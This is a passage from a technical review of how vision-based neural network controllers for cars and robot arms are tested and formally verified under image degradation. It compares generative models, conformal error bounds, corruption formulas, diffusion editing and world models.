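| Road, colour | Adversarial | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Road, colour | New | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The large gap on the road scenes probably overstates the improvement. The images Cai and colleagues used to train their generators are unpublished and may have looked different from the new test frames. The new colour model also received the true sun altitude of every test frame, while the adversarial generators ran with their latent variables set to the middle of the range. The runway comparison is more convincing because the adversarial generator was trained on the test frames and still did worse. But part of that gain could come from averaging, since a model that draws a faint dash where half the images have a dash gets a low pixel error.

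The proof method tries cheap analyses first:

1. It samples thousands of runs from each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any run ends in a collision.
2. For the other cells, it computes an enclosure forward in time.
3. Where that fails, it tightens the bounds and splits the cell into smaller ones, at most 36 in nearly all cases.
4. It analyses several steps at once, much as Cai and colleagues do.
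5. It works backward from the collision, computing which states could still lead to one in the time left, and checks whether the forward enclosure contains any of them.

On the grey images, Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells, including the 38 per cent that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Backward analysis contributed most, supplying 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs of safety. Analysing several steps at once added only three proofs, and Akinwande's team doesn't yet know why. The whole grid took 1,043 hours on H100 processors, nearly all of it on the previously unresolved cells.

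The method verified about 2,760 of the roughly 2,900 cells in which the camera images can determine the outcome. In the remaining 150, the car hit the obstacle although it could have stopped. This is a strong result for the controller, but it uses the old grey generator by Cai and colleagues, which has the lowest SSIM in the table. The result also does not take the sun's altitude into account.

Akinwande and colleagues use the new generator for the colour images, for which nobody had reported a proof at twenty images a second. After 550 GPU-hours, the method had proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498, so it had settled over 80 per cent of the grid. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. They expect the full grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The easy cells raise the percentage settled. If all the open cells are among the 2,900 where the images matter, the method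 has settled only about 1,100 of those.

Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the attention network that the original colour controller uses to estimate distance. In an attention network, every part of the image can influence every other part, and proof tools bound such networks poorly. They used a convolutional network instead. Given ten GPU-hours for each network, the tool proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network had an average distance error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network, so an engineer who wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate controller.

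In the proof, the sun's altitude can take a new value at every step, even jumping from the horizon to overhead between two frames. This makes the proof harder than necessary, but it also covers every gradual change of light, unlike the mountain car proofs, which keep the severity fixed.

Akinwande and colleagues modeled sun altitude, which is a lighting condition, but not blur or sensor noise. A contrast change would fit their design well because it also rescales and shifts brightness. Sensor noise would not fit well because it needs a separate random value for every pixel, so the proof would lose the advantage of having few inputs.

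### The generator is not the camera

All these proofs cover only the images that a generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Estornell and colleagues similarly point out that a reachable set computed with a learned generator may not contain every state the real system can reach. This is a serious objection, because the purpose of computing the set is to include all of those states.

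More faithful generators make a dangerous gap between generated and real images less likely, but a low average error does not limit the worst error. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera. Physical latent variables also help, because an engineer can test a claim such as "safe for every sun altitude from 0° to 90°" on the road. But the range only defines which conditions the proof is meant to cover, and the generator can still draw a low sun incorrectly.

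The geometric method of Estornell and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses no learned images. It divides the scene into objects and bounds every pixel based on how each object moves or turns as the state changes. Their formulation also allows changes in brightness and contrast, although they work only with movements. The scene must be simple enough to describe in this way, such as a pole on a cart.

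Another approach is to add a safety margin around the generated images. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that every real image lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some image the generator can produce for the same state. A proof that covers all images within $\varepsilon$ of the generated ones therefore covers the real ones too. The argument is valid, but the guarantee for real images depends on the assumption. To check it, Ma and colleagues searched for the latent values that best reproduced each test image and averaged the squared errors. An average over test images cannot show that every real image lies within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one.

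The margin may also have to be impractically large. The new colour generator's RMSE of 0.1181 corresponds to a typical squared distance of 43 between a generated image and the true one, summed over all 3,072 colour values. A margin of that size would allow about 160 of the 1,024 pixels to change by 0.3 in every colour. That is enough to hide a car that stands out only moderately from the road, and no controller can brake for a car that the image does not show. The idea looks more workable for the runway, where the best generator's typical error amounts to changing a single pixel by 0.36.

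Ma and colleagues tested their method on a physical one-tenth-scale car in a model city, after adapting the generator to 400 hand-labelled photographs. Instead of proving safety for all starting states, they checked a random sample of 2,000. Even if the tool proves every sampled state safe, the statistical formula they use guarantees only that at least 97 per cent of starting states are safe, with 95 per cent confidence.

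### Statistical bounds on the estimator's error

Waite and colleagues (2025) replaced generated images with a bound on the state estimator's error. They obtained the bound by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one.

Suppose engineers record nine runs and note the largest position error in each. In increasing order, the errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.15. If a tenth run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is at most 0.09, the eighth recorded value. In general, for $N$ recorded runs and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the limit is the recorded error at rank

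$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Because each recorded value is the largest error in a whole run, the limit holds for every step of the new run at once. The proof tool then replaces the camera, the generator and the estimator with "true position plus or minus 0.09" and computes the reachable set as before. The new run stays inside that set with at least 80 per cent probability.

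The estimator is much less accurate in some parts of the track than in others, so a single limit for the whole track is looser than necessary where the estimator is accurate. Waite and colleagues divided the track into regions with separate limits. To keep the total failure rate at 5 per cent, they allowed each of seven regions a rate of 0.7 per cent. They calibrated the limits on 1,500 runs, so each limit is the tenth-largest error recorded in its region. For starts between −0.51 and −0.49, the reachable set with one region was up to 0.94 wide, more than half the track. With seven regions, it was at most 0.115 wide. An earlier method, which sets a separate limit for each time step, gave 0.225.

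In the extended version, Geng and colleagues report that the limits for seven regions held in 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new runs, very close to the target. Computing the reachable sets took 256 hours, far less than for the 2023 proofs. However, the sets cover a range of starting positions only a tenth as wide, and a single, very mild blur setting.

The main assumption is that the recorded runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In practice, the new run must have the same controller, the same distribution of starting positions and the same mix of conditions. If the engineers retrain the controller, it visits different states and the old limits no longer apply. If they record runs with a blur of 0.005 and the car later meets a blur of 0.3, the limits don't apply either. Waite and colleagues leave to future work both a change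 of controller and a move from simulation to the real system.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the overall mix of conditions, not each condition separately. Suppose 4 per cent of the recorded runs take place in dense fog and the estimator fails in all of them. A 95 per cent limit may exclude all of these runs, because it can leave out the worst 5 per cent. Calibrating separately on foggy runs would solve this, if there are enough of them. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent takes at least 999 runs, and guaranteeing one in a million takes at least 999,999.

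The main advantage of conformal limits is that the recorded runs can come from a real camera, as long as something else measures the true position. The mountain car runs came from the simulator, so this study does not yet address the objection about real cameras either. The generator proofs have the advantage of covering every severity in a range, however rare.

It may be possible to combine the two approaches by computing a conformal bound on the difference between the estimates from real and generated images, then adding it to the estimate at every step of a generator proof. Waite and colleagues planned something similar in 2023. This would keep severity as an input and explicitly allow for the generator's errors, but it would also widen the enclosure at every step, in proofs that already took years of computing time.

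## Fixed corruption formulas and what they show about controllers

A tester can run the control loop with degraded images without using a generative model. A few lines of code between the simulator and the controller can blur each frame, change its contrast or add noise. If these fixed formulas reveal the same failures as a learned degradation model, there is little reason to train the model.

### Blur and noise as formulas

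Let $c(r,s)$ be the brightness of the clean image in row $r$ and column $s$. Horizontal motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of $k$ neighbouring pixels:

$$y(r,s)=\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}c(r,\,s-j).$$

The $k$ equal weights are the blur kernel. For motion in another direction, the program averages along a slanted line. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each pixel,

$$y(r,s)=\mathrm{clip}\big(c(r,s)+\sigma\,z(r,s)\big),$$

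where each $z(r,s)$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. The severity is $k$ for the blur and $\sigma$ for the noise. A contrast formula is the same blend with the mean grey that the mountain car images use.

The kernel length $k$ can have a physical meaning. If a car turns at 20° a second and the shutter stays open for 1/40 s, the camera sweeps through half a degree. At 10 pixels per degree, $k$ is 5. A formula can therefore depend on the car's state if someone knows how that state affects the image.

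Blur from forward motion is harder to imitate because the image moves outward from the point the car is heading toward, so no single straight blur kernel can reproduce it. Zoom blur, which averages several enlarged copies of the image, comes closer.

### How testers set the severity

The usual model for such tests is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, built for image classifiers. They applied 15 corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five severities to a standard set of photographs. A classifier must not train on these corruptions. Its score for each one is

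$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_s$ is its error rate at severity $s$ and AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick. The sum hides the severity at which a classifier starts to fail, which a controller's tester would want to know. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. The braking car's camera delivers images of exactly that size, so its results may not carry over to a full-size camera.

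Many testers still set severity by eye. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) strengthened each corruption until they themselves could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just below that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 snow and level 3 blur are therefore comparable only in how close they come to confusing a person, and a controller may fail at a much lower or higher level.

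Equal increases in a corruption setting also do not have equal effects. Under horizontal blur with a kernel $k$ pixels long, a vertical line one pixel wide keeps $1/k$ of its contrast. Lengthening the kernel from 1 to 3 pixels therefore removes two thirds of the original contrast, while lengthening it from 13 to 15 removes about 1 per cent. A long horizontal line keeps all of its contrast at any $k$.

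*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a dataset of real driving videos, records severity more carefully. Its five levels correspond to 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale shared by all twelve corruptions, and each clip's metadata include the actual settings, such as the size of the blur kernel. The dataset has 600 corrupted clips, made from ten clean 4.3-second clips filmed from a car in Michigan. Every corrupted frame lines up pixel for pixel with its original. The dataset therefore provides the clean image, severity and degraded image needed to train a degradation model, but that model would learn only Aher's formulas.

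Three of the ten clean clips show night driving and already contain some sensor noise. The added severity comes on top of this noise, which was not measured.

Aher also calculates a health score for each clip from the severity of the corruption, so the steady fall Aher reports as severity rises does not validate the score. Predicting the score from the image is a real test, and a baseline network did poorly at it. Its predictions correlated with the true score at 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but at −0.16 for sensor noise. These results are discouraging for estimating severity from real photographs, though a better network might manage it.

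DRIVE-C cannot show what a controller would do next, since a recorded video does not respond to steering.

### Closed-loop driving tests

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco tested DAVE-2, a convolutional network that learns steering and throttle from a human driver, in closed loop. They collected 38 types of image perturbation from the literature and kept 32 that left the scene recognisable. They tested each perturbation on ten roads at five severities, for 50 runs in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds.

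They applied most of the same perturbations to single frames for SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The table shows averages over the five severities for some of the perturbations:

| Perturbation | SegFormer, single frames (IoU) | Udacity (% successful) | Donkey Car (% successful) |
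|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86 | 98 |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84 | 94 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54 | 90 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 | 96 |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90 | 52 |
| Higher colour saturation | 0.65 | 68 | 46 |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24 | 82 |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56 | 46 |
| Rescaled picture | not tested | 70 | 46 |
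| Shifted picture | not tested | 20 | 64 |

False colours, snow and shifting the picture caused the most failures in Udacity. In Donkey Car, the worst were rescaling, phase scrambling (which disturbs the picture's frequency components) and higher saturation. Noise and blur did much less harm in both.

Single-frame accuracy did not predict the failures. Across the 31 perturbations measured both ways, the correlation between average IoU and success rate was 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, damaged SegFormer's labels about as much as any other perturbation but hardly affected the driving. Snow barely affected the labels but sent the Udacity car off the road in 35 of 50 runs.

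This may be partly because errors from noise redrawn each frame mostly cancel out in the control loop, while a shifted image causes the same position error in every frame.

But the comparison is between two networks that perform different tasks on different images. A fairer test would compare DAVE-2's steering errors on single frames with its failures in closed-loop driving. Even closed-loop results transferred poorly between the two simulators, with a correlation of only 0.30 between success rates. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulators' different vehicle dynamics caused this. The cause is still uncertain, because each simulator also had its own scenery and its own trained copy of DAVE-2.

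The success rate also doesn't show changes in how the car drives. With photon noise, the Udacity car completed all 50 runs, but it drove almost twice as fast, averaging 50 seconds instead of 97, and its position in the lane was more than three times as unsteady. The same happened in Donkey Car. The timings need some caution, since the average for successful runs with a shifted picture is 324 seconds, well above the time limit. The success rate also doesn't distinguish between types of failure. All eight failures with motion blur in Udacity were time-outs, while all 35 with snow were departures from the road.

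These results leave out zoom blur, the corruption that best matches driving forward at high speed, because it took too long to compute. It took 96 milliseconds per frame, and the limit was 33 so that the simulators could run in real time. A simulator that waits for each processed frame would not need this limit.

### Training on formulas

Training on images corrupted by the same formulas can make a controller more robust. In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues let DAVE-2 drive two new roads with perturbed images while a conventional controller recorded the correct commands. They then trained DAVE-2 on these recordings and tested it in Udacity's built-in weather, which the perturbations did not reproduce. The success rate rose from 14 to 57 per cent in fog, from 42 to 78 in rain and from 35 to 78 in snow.

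The success rate also rose in clear weather, from 64 to 78 per cent, so some of the gain probably came from the extra roads. Training a version on clean images of the same roads would have separated their effect from that of the corrupted images. The largest reported gain, from 5 to 85 per cent under a dark sky, looks like a misprint. The other percentages fit 14 runs per condition, and seven failures in 14 runs would make the success rate before training 50 per cent, not 5.

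*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes a later version of the software behind these tests. The software intercepts each camera frame, changes it and passes it to the controller, and it records the settings and random seeds so that a tester can repeat a failure. It also adds effects that persist from frame to frame, such as raindrops that land on the simulated lens and slide down it instead of flickering. Such persistence could change the result of a closed-loop test considerably, for the reasons that apply to fixed sensor patterns.

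The software can also search for combinations of road, perturbation and severity that make the controller fail. The search requires a ranking of perturbations by harmfulness, which Leonhard and colleagues based on DAVE-2's failure rates. Another controller would probably need its own ranking, given how much the results differed between the two simulators.

### Robot arms and blurred cameras

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its benchmark has four sets of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. The "noise" part degrades each frame before the model receives it, using five formulas (motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog) at ten severities. It does not include independent pixel noise.

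The model π0.5 completed 93.5 per cent of these degraded runs without any adaptation. Its success rate was similar with new lighting (96.2 per cent) and new background textures (96.0 per cent), but only 48.5 per cent when the camera moved to a new position. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 78.6 per cent with degraded images, a figure Li and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark.

They do not break the noise result down by type or severity, so we cannot tell which of the five caused most failures. The average could also hide a serious weakness. If each severity had the same number of runs and all the failures occurred at the strongest, the model would fail in 65 per cent of runs at that severity. Some of the failures might also have happened with clean images, but the comparison includes no clean result.

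The viewpoint problem was fairly easy to fix. Li and colleagues adjusted only the network's visual part, using one demonstration per task from the new camera position, and success rose to 90.8 per cent. The same method raised success on degraded images only from 93.5 to 94.6 per cent. For this model, a tester with limited time would learn more from moving the camera than from blurring the image.

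### Which parts of a simulated camera matter

In *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) changed one part of a camera simulation at a time and measured how much each change altered the performance of a perception network. In the main experiment, a small detector looked for red and green cones in a laboratory, where the researchers could photograph a real layout and recreate it in simulation. In the second experiment, a network labelled street scenes from a video game and from real cities.

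Lens shape and colour mattered most for the cones. Replacing the calibrated lens with an ideal pinhole camera stretched the cones near the image edges, and a detector trained on real images then behaved much less like it did on real images. When the simulation left out the real camera's colour cast, detectors trained on the simulated images transferred badly to real ones. Demosaicing (filling in missing colours from neighbouring pixels), the number of light rays per pixel and sensor noise made little difference.

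Using a generative network to redraw the whole scene so that it resembled real photographs had the largest effect. In the street scenes, this was the only change that altered the labelling network's performance by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results suggest that scene appearance and geometry deserve more effort than pixel noise, but Elmquist and colleagues tested only very weak noise. Their $\sigma$ of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image. That was reasonable for their well-lit scenes, where the real noise was even weaker. In the dark scene used earlier to illustrate photon noise, the standard deviation of a bright pixel was eight times their $\sigma$. Strong enough noise can clearly ruin perception, as in the driving benchmark, where Gaussian noise at the strongest level cut SegFormer's score from 0.66 to 0.23.

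Elmquist and colleagues also tested perception without a controller. Still, their pinhole result agrees with the results for shifted images in Udacity and the moved camera in the robot tests. In all three, changing where objects appeared in the image did more harm than modest damage to the pixels.

### Repairing the image before control

Corruption formulas can also supply training data for models that repair corrupted images. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) placed a generative model in front of a simulated racing car's controller to turn corrupted frames back into clean ones. They used five corruptions: darkness, salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, rain, fog and snow. In split A, they trained the repair models on darkness, salt-and-pepper noise and rain, and held out fog and snow for testing. In split B, they trained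 on darkness, salt-and-pepper noise and fog, and held out rain and snow.

They compared two main kinds of repair model, pix2pix and CycleGAN. Pix2pix learns from matching pairs of corrupted and clean images. CycleGAN can learn from two unmatched collections by translating images in both directions and checking that each image matches the original when translated back. Some versions also had a control loss like that of Geng and colleagues, here applied to clean and repaired images, which requires matching pairs even for CycleGAN.

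The table gives the root mean squared distance from the centre of the track, in metres, for the two corruptions left out of training. Unless stated otherwise, the controller is the original one, trained on clean images.

| Method | Fog and snow (split A) | Rain and snow (split B) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.70 | 2.19 |
| Controller retrained on corrupted images, no repair | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.09 | 2.00 |
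| CycleGAN | 1.62 | 1.79 |
| CycleGAN with control loss | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| Pix2pix | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Pix2pix with control loss | 1.94 | 1.78 |
| Pix2pix with control loss from the retrained controller | 2.04 | 1.52 |

In both splits, the car performed better with either CycleGAN version than with no repair. The pix2pix version that did best in split B made the car perform worse in split A, so CycleGAN looks like the safer choice for unanticipated corruptions.

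In split A, the best CycleGAN reduces the original controller's error in fog and snow by 11 per cent, from 1.70 m. The reduction appears to be 29 per cent when measured against the 2.13 m that Sobolewski and colleagues list for the original controller under "unseen" corruptions, because that figure pools all five corruptions. Without repair, the car drove better in fog (1.14 m) than in clear conditions (1.55 m). This odd result suggests that differences of a few tenths of a metre may be partly chance.

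The control loss also made the repair model specific to one controller. With the retrained controller, the best CycleGAN of split A gave an error of 2.36 m, slightly more than the same controller's error without repair. Clean-image models trained with a high control weight have the same weakness.

Repair can also harm good images. A classical deblurring method raised the error in clear conditions from 1.55 to 2.96 m. In 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that denoising every input raised a classifier's average corruption score from 76.7 to 82.1 per cent, where lower is better. They suspected that the denoiser slightly blurred images that had no noise. Sobolewski and colleagues plan to add a detector so that the car repairs only images that need it.

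### When a learned model is worth training

Where a good formula exists, it is usually a better tool for test runs than a generative model. Its output is exactly what the tester specified, and anyone can read the code and repeat the run. It works at any image size, and because it needs no training images, it cannot smudge objects that were missing from them. Most of the driving benchmark's formulas took less than 10 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary Apple processor. A formula can also place a fault over a chosen hazard, as HIDE does with artificial glare and dirt.

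"Exact" means only that the program follows its formula. Snow drawn by a formula may look little like snow on a real lens, so the tester has to compare it with real images as carefully as they would a network's output. Formulas work best for sensor noise, because a tester can calibrate the formula's two constants on the camera itself.

Fog lies somewhere in between. In uniform fog of brightness $A$, a pixel that shows an object at distance $d$ becomes

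$$y=c\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the density. With $\beta=0.03$ per metre, a car 30 m away keeps 41 per cent of its contrast and one 60 m away keeps 17 per cent. A filter that fades the whole picture equally misses this difference, which matters a great deal for braking. A simulator has the distance for every pixel, so it can use the full formula. Recorded video usually lacks these distances, and real fog is often patchy.

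A learned model is worthwhile when no adequate formula exists, or when the degradation depends on the state in a way nobody has written down. For example, Elmquist and colleagues had no access to their camera's internal processing and could only match the camera's average colours and brightness. A network could learn such effects from recordings, but only if the recordings cover the conditions in the test.

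Formal proof is the other common reason for using fixed formulas, though it applies less widely than it seems. Motion blur of a fixed length is a weighted sum of pixels, so a tester can put it in front of the controller as a linear layer. But the kernel length $k$, which sets the blur's severity, is a whole number, so covering a range of blurs requires either a separate proof for each length or some way of blending between lengths. A learned model avoids this problem because its severity input is continuous. Gaussian noise suits neither approach, partly because its magnitude has no upper limit.

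A tester should therefore run the control loop with the corruption formula closest to the degradation of interest before collecting data for a learned model. For the racing car, the simple fault model would have been enough.

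## Diffusion models and world models for realistic scenes

Corruption formulas and small degradation models alter an image without adding anything to the scene. At dusk, for example, headlights come on, windows light up and shadows fade, and adjusting the contrast reproduces none of these changes. A large generative model can redraw the whole scene at full size.

One option is to let a diffusion model edit each simulator frame before the controller receives it. If $E$ is the editor and $q$ is a text such as "foggy", the loop becomes

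$$x'=f(x,u),\qquad u=h\big(E(g_c(x),q)\big).$$

The simulator still computes the motion, so it still knows whether the car has left the road. A world model replaces the simulator as well. It predicts the next camera frame from the earlier frames and the controller's actions:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=M(\hat y_0,\dots,\hat y_t;\;u_0,\dots,u_t),\qquad u_t=h(\hat y_t).$$

The state $x$ no longer appears, so someone has to judge from the generated video whether the robot completed its task. (The small "world models" built for proofs keep the state and the law of motion and generate only the image.)

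### Editing frames from a driving simulator

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses ready-made diffusion models to test four lane-keeping controllers in the Udacity simulator. It compares three editing strategies. Instruction editing changes the whole frame according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road, which the simulator marks exactly, and paints everything around it to fit a description. Inpainting with refinement then adds noise to the whole painted image and removes it, guided by the text and the edges in the original frame. This blends the road into its new surroundings.

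Baresi and colleagues' list of 52 conditions covers weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. It includes fog, smoke and dust storms, but no lens or sensor faults such as dirt, blur or noise. They left out snow and rain because a slippery road calls for different driving, and the edit changes only the image. But they kept "winter", and a diffusion model may well add snow for that prompt.

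Plain inpainting is poorly suited to testing poor visibility because it copies the road pixels unchanged, and a lane-keeping controller relies on those pixels most. A "night" prompt produces a dark landscape with a daylit road, and a "foggy" prompt leaves the lane markings crisp.

### Prompts have no calibrated severity

The word "foggy" in a prompt does not specify how far the driver can see, and neither of the guidance scales of a diffusion model corresponds to fog density. The text guidance scale sets how strongly the model follows the prompt, and the image guidance scale sets how much of the original frame it preserves. Baresi and colleagues set them to 10 and 2, respectively, for instruction editing. Too much text guidance can change the road, while too much image guidance can leave the edit barely visible.

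The same prompt can also produce very different changes depending on the editing method. To measure how unfamiliar the edited images were, Baresi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the controllers' training images and measured its error in reconstructing the edited ones. For the three most unfamiliar conditions (dust storm, forest and night), the average error was 0.218 with instruction editing and 0.078 with inpainting.

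A tester could measure the fog afterwards, because the simulator knows the distance to every object. If an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $k$ of its contrast, the formula for uniform fog gives a density of

$$\beta=-\frac{\ln k}{d}.$$

If an object 30 m away keeps 41 per cent of its contrast in the edited frame, $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre. If another object at 60 m keeps 35 per cent, $\beta$ there is only 0.0175 per metre, so the frame does not show uniform fog. Measuring $\beta$ this way would give a rough severity for an image generated from a vague prompt, but the tester would still have to generate many images and keep those with the right value.

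### What the 600 failures show

Baresi and colleagues ran each controller under nine of the conditions with each strategy, which makes 108 runs of 2,000 frames. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times. In the simulator's own weather and lighting, the same controllers had 31 failures. This comparison is between totals, not failure rates, so it partly reflects how many conditions each set contains. The table adds up the published counts for each strategy:

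| Strategy | Failures in 36 runs | Images rejected by the road check | Time per image | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 411 | about 48% | 0.9 s | 77 min |
| Inpainting | 97 | under 1% | 1.2 s | 53 min |
| Inpainting with refinement | 92 | 12% | 2.2 s | 74 min |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, whose images people rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may themselves mislead a controller. The 92 failures found with refinement are probably better evidence of real weaknesses, because people rated those images the most realistic.

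The road check applies Lambertenghi and Stocco's one-class segmentation score to the road in the original and edited frames. A frame passes if the score is at least 0.9. To test the check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of frames, half of which had passed, and asked whether the road was the same. On 87 pairs, at least two thirds of the participants agreed:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
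|---|---|---|
| Frame passed | 48 | 3 |
| Frame rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper gives the rate of wrongly accepted images as 3 per cent, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. The share of accepted images that are wrong is more useful to a tester, and it is 3 of 51, or 6 per cent. At that rate, about 120 of the 2,000 frames in a run would show the wrong road. The check also rejected a quarter of the good images. These figures exclude the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

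Rejecting a good image wastes time and can also make the test too easy. If fog hides the far end of the road, the segmentation network detects a smaller road area, although the road has not changed. The check may then discard the images with the worst visibility.

InterFuser, a controller for city driving that uses three cameras and LiDAR, was tested in a second simulator, CARLA. It committed no infractions in the unedited scenes, but in the edited ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. Here the check also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. But segmentation marks where a traffic light is without showing which lamp is lit, so a frame with a dimmed or recoloured red lamp could pass. The 25 red-light cases are worth checking for this before blaming the controller. The LiDAR data also stayed clean, although real fog or dust would affect both the LiDAR and the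 cameras.

The edited images seem to share something with the simulator's own bad weather. When Baresi and colleagues continued training the lane-keeping controllers on a mixture of original and edited images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35 per cent on average and by up to 82 per cent in fog. They do not report how much of the reduction came from the extra training alone.

### Flicker and running cost

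A diffusion model starts each image from new random noise, so a tree beside the road can turn into a house in the next frame. No real camera would produce such a sequence, and a controller that uses several frames might react badly. This flicker can also make a test too lenient, because shifts of the lane edge that change direction from frame to frame mostly cancel in the control loop, as does sensor noise that is redrawn for each frame.

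Baresi and colleagues addressed both flicker and delay by training a fast CycleGAN for each condition and strategy, using 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames. Each network takes 12 milliseconds per image, which lengthens a run from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes. In CARLA, with three larger images per step, the run time rose from 16.6 to 19.9 minutes, while diffusion refinement took almost eight hours. Training the 36 networks took over 150 GPU-hours, about four hours each. Five levels of fog would require five networks and a diffusion model that could generate five distinct levels.

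The fast network gives similar outputs for similar frames, which should reduce flicker. But if it draws the lane edge too far left, it will probably do so for many frames in a row, and the errors will add up. The evaluation would not have revealed flicker or these repeated errors. Baresi and colleagues chose the best version of each network by FID, which ignores image order, and survey participants judged the diffusion models' images, not the fast networks'.

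In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) reduce flicker by giving the generator its own last frame as a reference. A prompt sets the weather and time of day. To keep the geometry right, they project the known positions of lane markings and other road users into each camera view. They chose this design over a world model because world models offer weak control over what appears in the image. Their loop runs at only two images a second, so a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m between images.

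### World models as test beds

Most recent work on testing controllers in world models concerns robot arms, where real trials are slow and a person has to reset the objects each time. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) trained a video model with 1.3 billion parameters on recordings of real robots. This model is over 300 times the size of the image generator that exceeded an H100's memory during a proof, so formally verifying it is not feasible for now.

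Eight controllers started from the first frames of real test runs from RoboArena, a public leaderboard, and continued inside the world model. After 30 seconds, GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, scored each run from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 runs, the controllers' scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours.

This is an impressive result for choosing between controllers, but parts of the method make it less informative about any single controller. When the robot touches an object, the object sometimes falls apart or changes shape in the video. Such a run scores three points because the fault lies with the world model. This is fair to the controller, but we can't tell from the run whether the controller would have succeeded. With success rates instead of points, the correlation fell to 0.901. GPT-4o also scored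 runs about one point higher than people did in a sample of roughly 100, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed.

Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to move the starting scenes to places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The scores there still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could be used to test robots before sending them to such places. But nobody ran the robots there, so the real ranking may differ. A world model whose output didn't depend on the surroundings at all would also reproduce the original ranking.

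### Correct rankings with wrong thresholds

An invented example shows how a world model can rank controllers perfectly and still mislead a tester about when they fail. Suppose that three controllers must succeed in at least 90 per cent of runs, and the tester wants to know how much contrast each needs. Each cell gives the real success rate, followed by the rate in the world model:

| Contrast | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
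|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98 / 98 | 94 / 96 | 90 / 93 |
| 0.7 | 96 / 97 | 80 / 94 | 60 / 90 |
| 0.5 | 70 / 95 | 45 / 90 | 20 / 84 |
| 0.3 | 20 / 92 | 13 / 84 | 6 / 77 |

The world model ranks the controllers correctly at every contrast, and the correlation between the average real and predicted rates is above 0.999. But the world model predicts that controller A meets the requirement down to a contrast of 0.3, where it actually fails in 80 per cent of runs. The correlation is high despite this error because shifts and changes of scale in the predicted rates do not affect it.

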